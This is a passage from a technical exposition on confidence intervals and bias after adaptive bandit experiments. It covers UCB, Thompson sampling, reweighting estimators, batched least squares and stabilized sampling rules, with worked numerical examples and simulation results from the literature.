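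Take two tied arms with standard normal rewards, a horizon of 10,000 and f = √(4 ln T) = 6.07. The average standardized error is −(1/6.07) × ½, or about −0.08. Each arm's pull count has a standard deviation of about 23% of its typical value of 5,000. (With UCB1's smaller f, rewards of standard deviation 1 would be exactly on the boundary that the theorem excludes. UCB1 does satisfy the theorem's conditions for rewards between 0 and 1.)

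Wang and colleagues prove that, for normal rewards and tied arms, the distribution of the standardized error mainly shifts by this average. Under the normal approximation, a standardized error below −1.645 should occur 5% of the time. The normal curve has height 0.103 at that point, so the shift raises the probability by about 0.082 × 0.103, to about 5.8%. The probability of an error above 1.645 falls to about 4.2%.

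A longer experiment reduces the bias very little. At 100 million rounds, the average is still −0.058 and the lower tail is 5.6%. Since f is proportional to √(ln T), squaring the horizon divides the bias by only 1.41. The relative distortion is larger for stricter tests. In Wang and colleagues' example of UCB1 with three tied arms and 1,000 rounds, a lower-tailed test at the 1% level has an error rate of about 1.5%.

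Analysts could correct a one-sided test by adding (σ/f)(1 − 1/m) to the standardized error, but they would have to know m, the number of tied arms. Wang and colleagues conjecture that arms with gaps much smaller than f/√T behave like tied arms. If so, analysts would need to know the number of nearly tied arms. When one arm is clearly best, the average of its standardized error shrinks at least as fast as f/T, and no correction is necessary.

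### Why two-sided intervals do better

In the example with two tied arms, the shift raises the probability of an error below −1.96 from 2.5% to about 3.0% and lowers the probability of one above 1.96 from 2.5% to about 2.0%. The total is still 5% because the normal curve has the same height at −1.96 and 1.96.

The reason is the symmetry seen earlier when only the leader of the first batch continues. To a first approximation, an arm's pull count rises after rewards above its mean by as much as it falls after rewards equally far below it. The extra pulls dilute some large positive errors, while a matching number of large negative errors remain because the arm is pulled less. MOSS breaks this balance because it can stop pulling an arm for all the remaining rounds.

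The cancellation is only approximate. A shift of 0.082 alone would lower two-sided coverage from 95% to 94.9%. Other effects of order 1/f² (about 0.03 in this example) could be larger, and Wang and colleagues leave them for future research.

Simulations suggest that these effects are small. Han and colleagues ran 1,000 experiments with two arms, 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, and report accurate coverage for both arms at a range of stated levels. Their bonus was apparently based on f = σ√(6 ln T), although the printed formula contains an extra division by T that would make the bonus negligible. With 1,000 runs, an estimate near 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so they could not have detected a small shortfall. In a larger simulation, described earlier, Fan and colleagues found coverage only slightly below 95% for the ordinary UCB rule.

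Khamaru and Zhang compared epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and a UCB rule in 5,000 simulated runs on two arms, both with mean 0.3 and standard normal noise. The distribution of arm 2's errors was clearly non-normal under epsilon-greedy and close to normal under UCB. In simulations of Kalvit and Zeevi's earlier example with one constant arm, the noisy arm's errors looked normal under UCB1 but not under Thompson sampling.

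### A smaller bias costs more regret

A larger f makes the pull counts less sensitive to noise, but it also sends more pulls to inferior arms. With fixed gaps, each inferior arm gets about f²/Δ_a² pulls and each pull loses Δ_a, so

regret ≈ f² Σ 1/Δ_a,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. The standardized bias is proportional to 1/f. Its product with the square root of the regret therefore tends to a constant that does not depend on f, as Wang and colleagues point out. Halving the bias of a tied arm takes twice the f and four times the regret.

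The extra pulls also improve precision, since doubling f halves the standard error of every clearly inferior arm's estimated mean. For an experimenter who wants to report all the arm means, this may matter more than the reduction in bias, because the bias does little harm to the coverage of two-sided intervals.

Making f much smaller would sharply increase regret. For rewards between 0 and 1, f = √(ρ ln t) keeps regret logarithmic for every fixed set of arms if ρ is above ½. Wang and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Salomon and others that regret grows like a power of T for some sets of arms if ρ is below ½. UCB1 uses ρ = 2, well above this threshold.

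### Few pulls on inferior arms

Suppose two treatments have success rates of 60% and 3%, and an experimenter runs UCB1 for 10,000 rounds. The gap Δ is 0.57, f²/Δ² is 57, and the full equation gives the worse treatment about 49 pulls, with about 1.5 expected successes.

Even if the experimenter had planned exactly 49 pulls in advance, the Wald interval would cover the true rate only about 77% of the time. With probability 0.97^49, or 22%, the treatment has no successes and the interval shrinks to a single point, as in the earlier example of rare clicks.

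Adaptive sampling makes the undercoverage slightly worse. If the treatment has no successes, its index falls faster and UCB1 pulls it about 45 times instead of 49. The probability of no successes is therefore 0.97^45, or 25%. Most of the undercoverage comes from the small sample, and only about three percentage points come from the algorithm's response to the data.

Other skewed rewards cause a milder version of the same problem. The skewness of an average of N_a independent rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√N_a, and for an inferior arm 1/√N_a is about Δ_a/f. Under UCB1, the skewness therefore decreases only like 1/√(ln T). In the example with two treatments, a horizon of 100 million rounds would raise the worse treatment's count from 49 to only about 113.

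Wang and colleagues also conclude that the main limitation for inferior arms is the small sample, not the bias, because the bias of the sample mean is of the order of the squared standard error. But coverage depends on the ratio of the bias to the standard error, and the standard error shrinks slowly here. By their formula, an inferior arm's standardized error averages −σ/f, twice the value for one of two tied arms with the same σ. In the example with σ = 1 and f = 6.07, the average is −0.16. If the tail formula for tied arms also applied to inferior arms, which they have not proved, a lower-tailed test at the 5% level would have an error rate of about 6.7%. For the treatment with a 3% success rate, σ is 0.17 and the average is −0.04, so the shortage of successes matters far more than the bias.

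## Reweighting the observations to restore a normal limit

The Wald interval works at long horizons under UCB1 because the pull counts become nearly deterministic. Under Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy, the counts stay random when arms are tied. But both algorithms choose arms at random, with probabilities the experimenter can compute and record in every round. An analyst can use these probabilities to weight the rewards so that the total variance of the weighted errors becomes nearly deterministic, even though the pull counts do not.

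Let e_t be the probability of sampling arm a in round t, given all earlier picks and rewards. Given this history, the error that round t adds to the arm's total has expected value zero, as in the martingale argument, and variance σ_a² e_t. Multiplying this error by a weight that depends only on e_t and the past keeps the expected value at zero and multiplies the variance by the square of the weight.

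| Weight on each reward | Variance of the weighted error in round t |
|---|---|
| 1 | σ_a² e_t |
| 1/e_t | σ_a² / e_t |
| 1/√e_t | σ_a² |

Equal weights give the sample mean, whose total variance depends on the path of the sampling probability e_t. With weights of 1/√e_t, the variances add up to exactly σ_a² T whatever path e_t takes, so the variance condition of the martingale central limit theorem holds.

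The theorem also requires that no single term dominate, which limits how small the sampling probability e_t can be. One reward contributes a weighted error of about σ_a/√e_t, while the whole sum has standard deviation σ_a√T. Their ratio is 1/√(T e_t), so e_t must stay well above 1/T. At T = 10,000, the ratio is 0.04 when e_t is 5% and 0.32 when e_t is 0.1%.

### Inverse probability weighting

The oldest of these weights is 1/e_t, and its purpose is to remove bias. The estimate is

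μ̂_IPW = (1/T) Σ_t 1{A_t = a} R_t / e_t,

where 1{A_t = a} equals 1 if the algorithm picks arm a in round t and 0 otherwise. An arm with a sampling probability of 10% supplies a reward in about one round in ten, and each of those rewards counts ten times. Every round therefore contributes μ_a on average, and the estimate is unbiased at every horizon. The divisor T is a fixed number, so unlike N_a it cannot be correlated with the errors.

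Weighting observations by the inverse of their sampling probabilities gives the estimate a heavy-tailed distribution when those probabilities are small. Suppose an advertisement's sampling probability has fallen to 0.1% in an experiment of 1,000 rounds. If the algorithm shows it once more and the viewer clicks, that click has a weight of 1,000 and raises the estimated click rate by 100 percentage points. In most repetitions of the experiment, no such click occurs and the estimate is a little too low.

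The variance also depends on the size of the mean. One term of the sum has variance (σ_a² + μ_a²)/e_t − μ_a². If rewards have mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and e_t is 10%, the variance is 910. Most of it comes from whether a reward was observed, which gives no information about μ_a.

The augmented version removes that part with a prediction m_t, which can be any number computed from earlier rounds, such as the arm's sample mean so far. Each round gets a score

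Γ_t = m_t + 1{A_t = a} (R_t − m_t) / e_t,

and the estimate is the average of the scores. The second term has expected value μ_a − m_t, so the score is unbiased even if the prediction is poor. Its variance is

σ_a²/e_t + (μ_a − m_t)² (1 − e_t)/e_t.

In the example the variance falls from 910 to 10 with a perfect prediction, and to 12.25 with one that is off by 0.5.

Even a perfect prediction leaves a variance of σ_a²/e_t, which changes as the sampling probability changes. Hadad and colleagues describe a two-stage trial that gives the arm leading at the halfway point 90% of the later rounds. With σ = 1, the average of the scores has a standard error of 1.25/√T for the leading arm and 2.45/√T for the trailing arm. The distribution of that average is therefore a mixture of a narrow curve and a wide one, even though no sampling probability drops below 10%.

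### Weights that fix the total variance

Hadad and colleagues keep the augmented scores but average them unequally:

μ̂_h = Σ_t h_t Γ_t / Σ_t h_t.

The weight h_t may depend on earlier rounds and on e_t, but not on the reward in round t. If the prediction is accurate, the numerator's error in round t has variance h_t² σ_a²/e_t. The weights should therefore make Σ h_t²/e_t the same in every repetition.

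They do this by treating the total as a stick of length 1. In each round the analyst breaks off a fraction λ_t of what remains and chooses h_t so that h_t²/e_t equals that piece:

h_t²/e_t = λ_t (1 − Σ_{s<t} h_s²/e_s).

The last round is assigned the remainder, so the pieces always add up to 1. The fraction λ_t can depend on the past, which gives the analyst considerable freedom in choosing it.

The simplest choice is to make every piece equal to 1/T by setting λ_t = 1/(T − t + 1), which gives h_t = √(e_t/T). Luedtke and van der Laan had proposed such weights in 2016 for a different problem. The score already divides the reward by e_t, so weighting the score in proportion to √e_t weights the reward in proportion to 1/√e_t.

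Equal pieces do not give the shortest interval. The variance of the estimate is proportional to Σ(h_t²/e_t) / (Σ h_t)², which is smallest when h_t is proportional to e_t. But those weights nearly reproduce the sample mean, and to build them from the stick the analyst would need to know the future sampling probabilities. Hadad and colleagues approximate them for Thompson sampling with

λ_t = e_t · 1/(T − t + 1) + (1 − e_t) · t^(−α) / [t^(−α) + (T^(1−α) − t^(1−α))/(1 − α)].

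The formula averages two forecasts. If arm a is the best arm, its sampling probability will stay near 1, and the remaining variance should be spread evenly over the remaining rounds. If arm a is not the best, its sampling probability will fall like t^(−α), and earlier rounds should get more of the variance. Under Thompson sampling, e_t is the algorithm's current probability that arm a is best, so it serves as the weight on the first forecast.

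The normal limit holds if sampling probabilities fall no faster than

e_t ≥ C t^(−α), with C > 0 and α < 1.

The rewards also need slightly more than a finite variance, and either the prediction must converge to the arm mean or the sampling probability must converge. Ordinary Thompson sampling with a clear gap falls just outside this limit, because it pulls an inferior arm only on the order of ln T times, which corresponds to a sampling probability of order 1/t. The weights aren't needed there, since the Wald interval is already valid at long horizons. To use them for tied arms, the experimenter must build a minimum sampling probability into the algorithm beforehand.

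Hadad and colleagues tested the method on three arms with uniform noise between −1 and 1, under Thompson sampling with a minimum sampling probability of t^(−0.7)/3. The arm means were equal, 0.1 apart or 0.5 apart, and the experiments used horizons up to 100,000 and 100,000 repetitions. Intervals from both weighting schemes had roughly correct coverage in all three settings, even for the worst arm at the largest gap, which got only about 50 pulls in the longest experiments. Wald intervals undercovered severely when the gaps were small or zero. Equally weighted scores gave much wider intervals for the worst arm, and their standardized errors were far from normal when the arms were tied. The forecasting weights gave shorter intervals than equal pieces for rarely sampled arms. The sample mean often had a smaller mean squared error than any of the weighted estimates, especially when the gaps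 were large.

The two-stage trial shows what the weights do and don't correct. The table gives long-horizon values for one of two tied arms, calculated with accurate predictions. The last two columns compare the widths of the weighted and Wald intervals.

| Estimate | Average error, in units of σ/√T | Average standardized error | Width if the arm leads at half-time | Width if it trails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
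| Sample mean | −0.27 | −0.09 | – | – |
| Equally weighted scores | 0 | +0.11 | +4% | +34% |
| Scores weighted by √e_t | −0.15 | 0 | +1% | +7% |

Inverse probability weighting gives an unbiased estimate, but its standardized error is too high on average because the standard error is smaller in repetitions where the arm did well in the first half. The square-root weights leave the estimate biased but remove the bias from the standardized error, which determines coverage. In this trial, all three two-sided intervals cover 95% because of the symmetry between tied arms described earlier, so the weights matter only for one-sided statements. Under fully sequential Thompson sampling, where the Wald interval covers about 90%, they also matter for two-sided intervals.

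To estimate the difference between two arm means, Hadad and colleagues weight each arm's estimate separately and subtract one from the other. Their theorem for this case requires the ratio of the two estimated variances to converge, which need not happen when arms are tied. Applying one set of weights to the difference between the two arms' scores avoids this requirement, but Hadad and colleagues found that it gave less power.

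### Standardizing each batch separately

If the algorithm updates its sampling probabilities only between batches, the analyst can get the same effect without predictions or recorded probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' method, batched ordinary least squares, estimates the difference δ = μ_1 − μ_2 between two arm means from B batches of n rounds each.

In batch b, let n_1b and n_2b be the arms' pull counts, d_b the difference between their sample means, and

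k_b = √(n_1b n_2b / n).

Since the two counts add up to n, the standard error of d_b is σ/k_b, and the batch has standardized error Z_b = k_b (d_b − δ)/σ. Given the earlier batches, batch b is an ordinary randomized experiment with one fixed sampling probability. Z_b is then approximately standard normal whatever that probability happens to be, so it is also nearly independent of the batches before it. The sum of the B standardized errors divided by √B is again approximately standard normal, and solving for δ gives

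δ̂ = Σ_b k_b d_b / Σ_b k_b, with standard error σ√B / Σ_b k_b.

Suppose we run two batches of 100 rounds with σ = 1, using Thompson sampling with sampling probabilities kept between 10% and 90%, and get the following results.

| Batch | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | d_b | k_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 pulls, mean 0.50 | 50 pulls, mean 0.20 | 0.30 | 5 |
| 2 | 90 pulls, mean 0.40 | 10 pulls, mean 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 |

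After the first batch, arm 1 leads by 1.5 standard errors. Thompson sampling would pick it with probability 93%, but the algorithm caps this at 90%. The batched estimate of the difference between the arms is (5 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.10)/8 = 0.225, with a standard error of √2/8 = 0.177 and a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.57. The Wald interval, which pools the batches, runs from −0.08 to 0.52. The batched interval is 15% wider because the second batch always contributes half of the total variance, even though its observations are split unevenly between the arms.

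The method fails or loses precision if a batch contains too few pulls of one arm. If batch b has no pulls of an arm, d_b is undefined. If the second batch had only one pull of arm 2, k_2 would be about 1 and the standard error would be 0.236, larger than the 0.2 from the first batch alone. Adding the second batch improves precision here only if it contains at least five pulls of each arm.

The analyst also cannot discard a batch because its allocation is lopsided. Under Thompson sampling, a lopsided second batch follows an extreme difference between the arm means in the first batch, so discarding the second batch would leave the first batch's extreme errors at full weight.

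Very small counts also undermine the normal approximation within a batch, since one arm's mean can depend on a single reward from a skewed distribution. Zhang and colleagues therefore require sampling probabilities of at least n^(−α) for some α < 1, so that each arm's expected count in every batch is at least n^(1−α), which grows with the batch size. Their other assumptions are the same as for unweighted least squares. In small batches, even a generous minimum probability can leave an arm with no pulls. With 25 rounds and a sampling probability of 10%, this happens 7% of the time.

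In their simulations with batches of 25 and tied arms, the usual test rejected too often. In experiments with fewer than about 300 rounds, the batched test kept its error rate closer to 5% than the weighted scores of Hadad and colleagues did. From 500 rounds on, both were reliable, and the weighted scores had slightly more power to detect a difference of 0.25.

The batched method also works if the rewards of both arms drift equally over time, as when users of an app lose interest. Each d_b compares rewards from the same batch, so the drift cancels. In simulations with such a drift, the batched test kept its error rate and sometimes had much more power than the alternatives, which have no guarantee under drift.

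### Weights that depend only on the order of the pulls

Deshpande and colleagues proposed a method called W-decorrelation that needs no sampling probabilities. It starts from a least-squares estimate and adds back a weighted sum of the residuals. For an arm mean, let X_i be the reward from the arm's i-th pull. The estimate is

μ̂_W = μ̂_a + Σ_i w_i (X_i − μ̂_a), with w_i = (1/(1+λ)) (λ/(1+λ))^(i−1).

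At each pull, w_i minimizes the squared distance between 1 and the sum of the weights through w_i, plus λ times w_i². Here λ is a positive number the analyst chooses, unrelated to the fractions λ_t above. The distance from 1 controls how much of the original bias remains and the squared weights control the variance, so each w_i balances the two.

Substituting the weights splits the error into two parts:

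μ̂_W − μ_a = (λ/(1+λ))^(N_a) (μ̂_a − μ_a) + Σ_i w_i (X_i − μ_a).

If the arm has many more than λ pulls, the first part is negligible. The second part is then a sum of independent errors with weights fixed in advance, so it is approximately normal for large λ, with variance close to σ²/(2λ + 1). The weights decline geometrically, so the first λ pulls get about 63% of the total weight and late pulls get very little.

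This makes the choice of λ delicate. Suppose an arm has 50 pulls. With λ = 10, less than 1% of the original error remains, but the standard error is 0.22σ, as if the arm had been pulled only 21 times. With λ = 50, the formula gives a standard error of 0.09σ, but 37% of the original error remains and the interval doesn't account for it. The interval would cover the true mean only about 79% of the time even if the experimenter had fixed the 50 pulls in advance.

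Deshpande and colleagues require λ to be small relative to the smallest likely pull count. In their bandit simulations, they set it to the 5th percentile of the smaller arm's pull count. They ran epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and an upper confidence bound rule 5,000 times each, for 1,000 rounds on two arms with equal means, and estimated the average of the two means. The new intervals were wider than the Wald intervals and had better coverage at every stated confidence level, often reaching that level. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* reports that the new intervals' coverage was very sensitive to the tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that the method had reliable error rates but very low power.

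For a plain arm mean, a simpler way to use the same idea is to average the arm's first 50 rewards and ignore the rest, provided the algorithm is certain to pull the arm at least 50 times. The ordinary interval is then valid because the sample size does not depend on the data. Its standard error is 0.14σ, compared with 0.22σ for W-decorrelation with λ = 10. But W-decorrelation also applies to linear regressions and time series, which have no such block of independent draws.

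### Square-root weights in general models

Zhang, Janson and Murphy's 2021 article on M-estimators extends the 1/√e_t weights to any estimate that maximizes a sum over the observations, such as least squares or maximum likelihood. The analyst multiplies each observation's term by

W_t = √(q_t / e_t),

where e_t is now the sampling probability of the arm actually picked and q_t is a probability for that arm that the analyst specifies before the experiment. For a single arm mean with constant q_t, the result is a weighted average of the rewards:

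μ̂_a = Σ R_t/√e_t ÷ Σ 1/√e_t,

with both sums over the rounds that picked arm a. The standard error is σ√T divided by the second sum. Hadad and colleagues also considered this average and found it practically indistinguishable from their augmented version. If sampling probabilities change only between batches, it is also nearly the same as standardizing the arm's own mean within each batch.

The specified probabilities q_t can shorten the interval. They give the weighted error in round t a variance of σ² q_t, which may change over time but is known in advance. Suppose the analyst expects an arm's sampling probability to fall like t^(−0.7) and sets q_t to match. If the forecast is correct, W_t is nearly constant and the interval is about as short as the Wald interval. A wrong forecast lengthens the interval but leaves it valid, provided the ratio q_t/e_t stays between two positive constants.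 If q_t is constant over time, this condition again implies a minimum sampling probability.

Under these conditions the guarantee is uniform over all gaps, including near ties. The theorem also assumes that the analyst's model of the rewards is correct for every arm and context.

In the article's simulations, Thompson sampling chose between two equally good arms, with sampling probabilities between 5% and 95% and rewards that depended on the context. The 90% confidence regions from unweighted least squares and unweighted logistic regression undercovered significantly, and more rounds did not improve their coverage. The weighted regions had reliable coverage. For the arms' relative effect, the version with a theoretical guarantee was conservative but comparable in volume to the unweighted region. The weighted least-squares regions were much smaller than those from W-decorrelation.

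Contextual bandits raise two further difficulties. First, the variance of a score depends on how the current rule treats every possible context, so the analyst has to estimate it. Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference*, estimate it from earlier rounds, reweighted by the ratio of the current sampling probabilities to the earlier ones. They prove a normal limit for the average reward of a fixed policy if sampling probabilities fall no faster than t^(−1/2), and their intervals came close to nominal coverage in experiments on 57 datasets. Second, when the model of the rewards is wrong, the straight line that best fits an arm's rewards depends on the contexts in which the algorithm used the arm. *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (2025) defines the target relative to one fixed evaluation policy, so that the target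 stays the same as the algorithm adapts. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, use full inverse probability weights to recover the fit over all contexts. They allow sampling probabilities to fall like t^(−α) for any α < 1, but require the inverse probabilities, suitably scaled, to converge. They show that this convergence can fail under LinUCB, a contextual upper confidence bound algorithm, when its working model is wrong.

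### The cost in width and regret

For an arm mean, the pull count is close to the sum of the sampling probabilities, so the cost of square-root weights has a simple formula. Relative to the Wald interval, the weighted interval is longer by the factor

√(average of e_t) / (average of √e_t),

where both averages run over all rounds. The factor is 1 if the sampling probability never changes and greater than 1 otherwise. It is small for moderate changes, as in the two-stage trial, and large for an arm that the algorithm gradually abandons. The table assumes a sampling probability proportional to t^(−α) and a long horizon.

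| α | Square-root weights | Equally weighted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0% | +0% |
| 0.5 | +6% | +15% |
| 0.7 | +19% | +40% |
| 0.9 | +74% | +129% |

The α = 0.7 row matches the slowest sampling that Hadad and colleagues allowed in their simulations. Their forecasting weights should recover part of the 19%, because these weights assign more of the variance to early rounds.

W-decorrelation lengthens the intervals more. In the two-stage trial with 1,000 rounds, the trailing arm gets about 300 pulls, and λ has to be about 65 to leave only 1% of the original error. The interval is then 51% longer than the Wald interval for the trailing arm and 131% longer for the leading arm. The increase is larger for the leading arm because its 400 extra pulls get almost no weight.

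These comparisons use the Wald interval's width as the standard, although that interval is too short whenever it undercovers.

The minimum sampling probability also increases regret. For the advertisements with click rates of 12% and 10% and a horizon of 10,000, a constant minimum of 5% forces about 500 showings of the worse advertisement and loses 10 clicks on average. The standard error of its click rate is then at most about 1.3 percentage points. A minimum of t^(−0.7)/2 forces only about 25 showings and loses half a click. If the algorithm shows the advertisement no more often than that, the standard error is about 6 percentage points before any weighting. The normal approximation is also poor with only 2.5 expected clicks, whatever weights are used.

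### Algorithms that do not randomize

Probability weighting does not work for UCB1 and other deterministic algorithms, because each arm's sampling probability given the past is either 0 or 1. In rounds where it is 0, the arm cannot supply a reward, and weighting the observed rewards cannot correct for the missing one. The inverse probability formula would sum the arm's rewards and divide by T, which gives about half the true mean for two tied arms under UCB1. Square-root weights would all equal 1 and return the ordinary sample mean.

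The same problem arises when an experimenter permanently drops an arm for being far behind, even if the algorithm randomizes among the remaining arms.

Hadad and colleagues mention a proposal to replace the missing probabilities with the arm's past sampling frequency, bounded away from zero, but this does not guarantee a normal limit. W-decorrelation can still be used because it requires only a lower bound on the pull counts. An analyst has little reason to use it under UCB1, since the Wald interval is already valid at long horizons. MOSS is deterministic and unstable, so W-decorrelation is one of the few options left for it, along with averaging a fixed number of early pulls.

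An experimenter can avoid the problem by building random choices into the design. If a two-armed experiment follows UCB1 with probability 90% in each round and otherwise picks an arm by coin toss, every sampling probability is a known 5% or 95%, so all the weights in this section can be computed. As with epsilon-greedy, a constant share of random rounds makes regret grow linearly with the horizon.

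## Sampling rules designed to keep Wald intervals valid

Weighting the observations widens the interval but doesn't change the algorithm. An experimenter can instead change the algorithm beforehand so that every pull count settles near a non-random value. The analyst can then use the ordinary Wald interval without weights or recorded probabilities, but regret increases. UCB1's pull counts already settle this way, and recent work modifies Thompson sampling and EXP3, an algorithm based on mirror descent, so that theirs do too.

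### Wider draws in Thompson sampling

Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, change one number in the Gaussian algorithm. For rewards with σ = 1, the draw for arm a becomes

μ̂_a + √(γ/N_a) Z_a.

Standard Thompson sampling has γ = 1. Here the experimenter sets γ before the experiment, and it grows slowly with the horizon.

With two arms, the probability of sampling arm 1 is now Φ(D/√γ) instead of Φ(D), where D is the standardized difference between the sample means. If the arms are tied, the typical size of D does not grow with the horizon, but √γ does, so the probability moves toward one half. The simulations use γ = 4(ln T)^0.4, which is 9.7 at 10,000 rounds. An arm that leads by 1.5 standard errors is then sampled with probability 68% instead of 93%.

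The proof uses the law of the iterated logarithm to show that, with probability tending to 1, both sample means stay within √(7 ln ln T / N_a) of the true mean throughout the experiment. Every sampling probability therefore lies between Φ(−x) and Φ(x), where x = √(14 ln ln T / γ). If γ grows faster than ln ln T, both bounds tend to one half, and so does each arm's share of the pulls.

At 10,000 rounds these limits are 4% and 96%, so the proof is of little use for an experiment of that length. A linear approximation is more informative and gives a tied arm's share a standard deviation of about 0.33/√γ, or 10 percentage points here. Under standard Thompson sampling the share is close to uniform, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. Reducing the standard deviation to one point would take a γ of about 1,000.

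An inferior arm with gap Δ and j pulls wins a round with probability roughly exp(−jΔ²/(2γ)), so the wait for its next pull is about exp(jΔ²/(2γ)) rounds. The waits grow so fast that the last few take up most of the experiment. Setting the wait equal to T gives

N_a ≈ 2γ ln T / Δ²,

which is γ times the count under standard Thompson sampling. The regret bound rises by at most the same factor, up to constants. Halder, Pan and Khamaru call this a modest cost, since their theorem has γ growing more slowly than √(ln T), but a factor of 9.7 is not small. Their test case has four arms with means 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. By the formula, its regret over 10,000 rounds is about 540 with the wider draws and 55 without them. An even split would lose 3,750.

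They show coverage only in plots. With two tied arms, intervals after standard Thompson sampling systematically undercovered, consistent with the 90% coverage that Han's quantiles imply for a 95% interval. With four arms and the wider draws, every arm's coverage was close to the stated level, for levels from 75% to 99%. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of estimated coverage near 95% is 0.2 percentage points. The theorem assumes normal rewards and at most two tied best arms.

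### More tied arms and an explicit bonus

Yan and Zhong removed both restrictions in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*. Their theorem allows any fixed number of tied arms and any noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. It requires only that γ tend to infinity and γ(ln T)²/T tend to zero.

With three or more tied arms, differences in how much the draws vary help balance the counts. Suppose three tied arms have 50%, 25% and 25% of the pulls, and all their sample means are exactly right. The draws for the arm with the most pulls vary least, so that arm produces the largest draw with probability 30.4%, compared with 34.8% for each of the others. All three shares therefore drift toward one third. Errors in the sample means change these probabilities by order 1/√γ, which is too little to stop the drift once γ is large.

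The theorem holds even if γ grows as slowly as ln ln ln T. At 10,000 rounds this equals 0.8, which would make the draws narrower than in standard Thompson sampling. In simulations, Yan and Zhong use (1 + ln ln T)², which is about 10 for the same number of rounds. They also sharpen the formula for inferior arms by replacing ln T with ln(T/γ), which lowers the regret in the four-armed example from 540 to about 400.

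Their second rule keeps the original variance and adds an exploration bonus. The algorithm pulls the arm with the largest value of

μ̂_a + (√(2β ln T) + Z_a) / √N_a.

Over T rounds, the largest of the random draws Z_a reaches about √(2 ln T), which matches the bonus term when β = 1, so an extreme draw could override the bonus. As β tends to infinity, the draws become negligible relative to the bonus. Tied arms then get equal shares, and an inferior arm gets about 2β ln T / Δ² pulls. With β = 10, regret on clearly inferior arms is roughly ten times that of UCB1. UCB1 already provides a normal limit, but this rule also keeps the choice of arm random.

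Yan and Zhong compared both rules with standard Thompson sampling on six arms with means 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, using 5,000 runs. After standard Thompson sampling, coverage was clearly below 95% for the 95% interval at every horizon tested, and well below 80% for the 80% interval. Coverage after both modified rules was close to the stated levels. Raising γ or β beyond the default added regret but improved coverage very little. They also ran a one-sided 5% test of whether one arm beats another. When the arms were equal, the test rejected too often after standard Thompson sampling but near 5% of the time after the modified rules. It also detected real differences more often after the modified rules, presumably because they pull the worse arm more.

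These theorems about Thompson sampling hold for fixed gaps. The formula Φ(D/√γ) suggests that near ties are also harmless. A gap of h/√T shifts D by at most about h/(2σ), and dividing by √γ shrinks that shift along with the noise.

### Penalizing lopsided allocations

EXP3 is an older algorithm for rewards that an adversary may choose. It uses losses between 0 and 1, so a click might count as 0 and no click as 1. It samples each arm a with probability p_a and updates these probabilities after every round to reduce the expected loss, Σ p_a × (mean loss of arm a). The update is a form of mirror descent, a version of gradient descent suited to probabilities. If two arms tie for best, every split of probability between them gives the same expected loss, so minimizing that loss does not determine the split.

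Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization*, add the penalty −λ Σ ln p_a, which is smallest when all arms have equal probability and grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. With EXP3's usual multiplicative updates, a round has four steps:

1. Draw an arm from the current probabilities and observe its loss ℓ.
2. Estimate the loss of the drawn arm as ℓ/p_a and that of every other arm as 0. Then subtract λ/p_a from every arm's estimate.
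3. Multiply each probability by exp(−η × estimate), where η = 1/√T.
4. Adjust the probabilities so that they add up to 1 and none is below a floor ε.

The subtraction in step 2 helps arms with small probabilities. The probabilities stop drifting when this help offsets the gaps, which means that λ/p_a = Δ_a + c for some constant c shared by all arms. Taking the floor into account, the target is

p*_a = max( ε, λ/(Δ_a + c) ),

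where c makes the targets add up to 1. Tied arms have equal targets. Because each step is small, the noise averages out, and each arm's average sampling probability divided by its target converges to 1. The pull counts then settle as well. A penalty based on squares or entropy would control only the difference from the target, which is not enough for an arm whose target shrinks to zero.

The theorem sets λ = γ ln T/√T and ε = h/√T, where γ tends to infinity and h grows faster than γ ln T. For K arms, it bounds the difference between the distribution of the standardized error and the normal distribution by a constant times

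Ψ^(1/3) + T^(−1/5) h^(−4/5), with Ψ³ = 120 [3K ln K / γ + γ (ln T)² / h²].

The bound holds at every horizon and for gaps of any size, including near ties, but it is far too loose for practical use. With two arms and γ = ln ln T, a choice that Halder, Sengupta and colleagues suggest, Ψ falls below 1 only when ln ln T exceeds 499. The bound shrinks at best like γ^(−1/9), so halving it requires a γ at least 512 times as large.

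They bound the regret by K√T times a factor of order (γ ln T)² + h and describe the extra regret as polylogarithmic. For clearly inferior arms, the extra regret is larger than this suggests, because the floor alone forces at least h√T pulls of every arm, while Thompson sampling and UCB1 pull such arms only on the order of ln T times. For the advertisements with click rates of 12% and 10%, with a horizon of one million and the suggested values γ = ln ln T and h = (ln T)², the worse advertisement's target is 43% of the rounds, which loses about 8,600 clicks. An even split would lose 10,000 and UCB1 about 860.

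The simulations include no run without the penalty, so results with and without it can't be compared. With three arms, binary outcomes, 100,000 rounds and 1,000 runs, the plotted coverage followed the stated level when the means were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. When all three arms were identical, each arm's share of the samples concentrated around one third and the errors looked normal. It is unclear how adaptive the algorithm was in these runs, because the printed floor, (ln T)³/√T, equals 4.8 at this horizon, and with three arms no floor can exceed one third.

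The penalty also protects against corrupted data. With a larger λ and ε, the normal limit still holds if an adversary changes the losses by a total of order T^β, for any β below ½, but regret rises to order T^(½+β). By contrast, corruption of order ln T can be enough to make UCB-type algorithms pull a bad arm in most rounds.

Similar results exist for linear contextual bandits, where the expected reward is a linear function of observed features. Fan, Tan and Wei (2025) established inference guarantees for LinUCB. Praharaj and Khamaru's *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* established them for a penalized version of EXP4, which extends EXP3 to choosing among policies. In both cases the analyst can use the ordinary least-squares interval. According to Halder, Sengupta and colleagues, the penalty used for EXP4 fails in the basic multi-armed model, so they needed a different one.

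### Stability rules out the best worst-case regret

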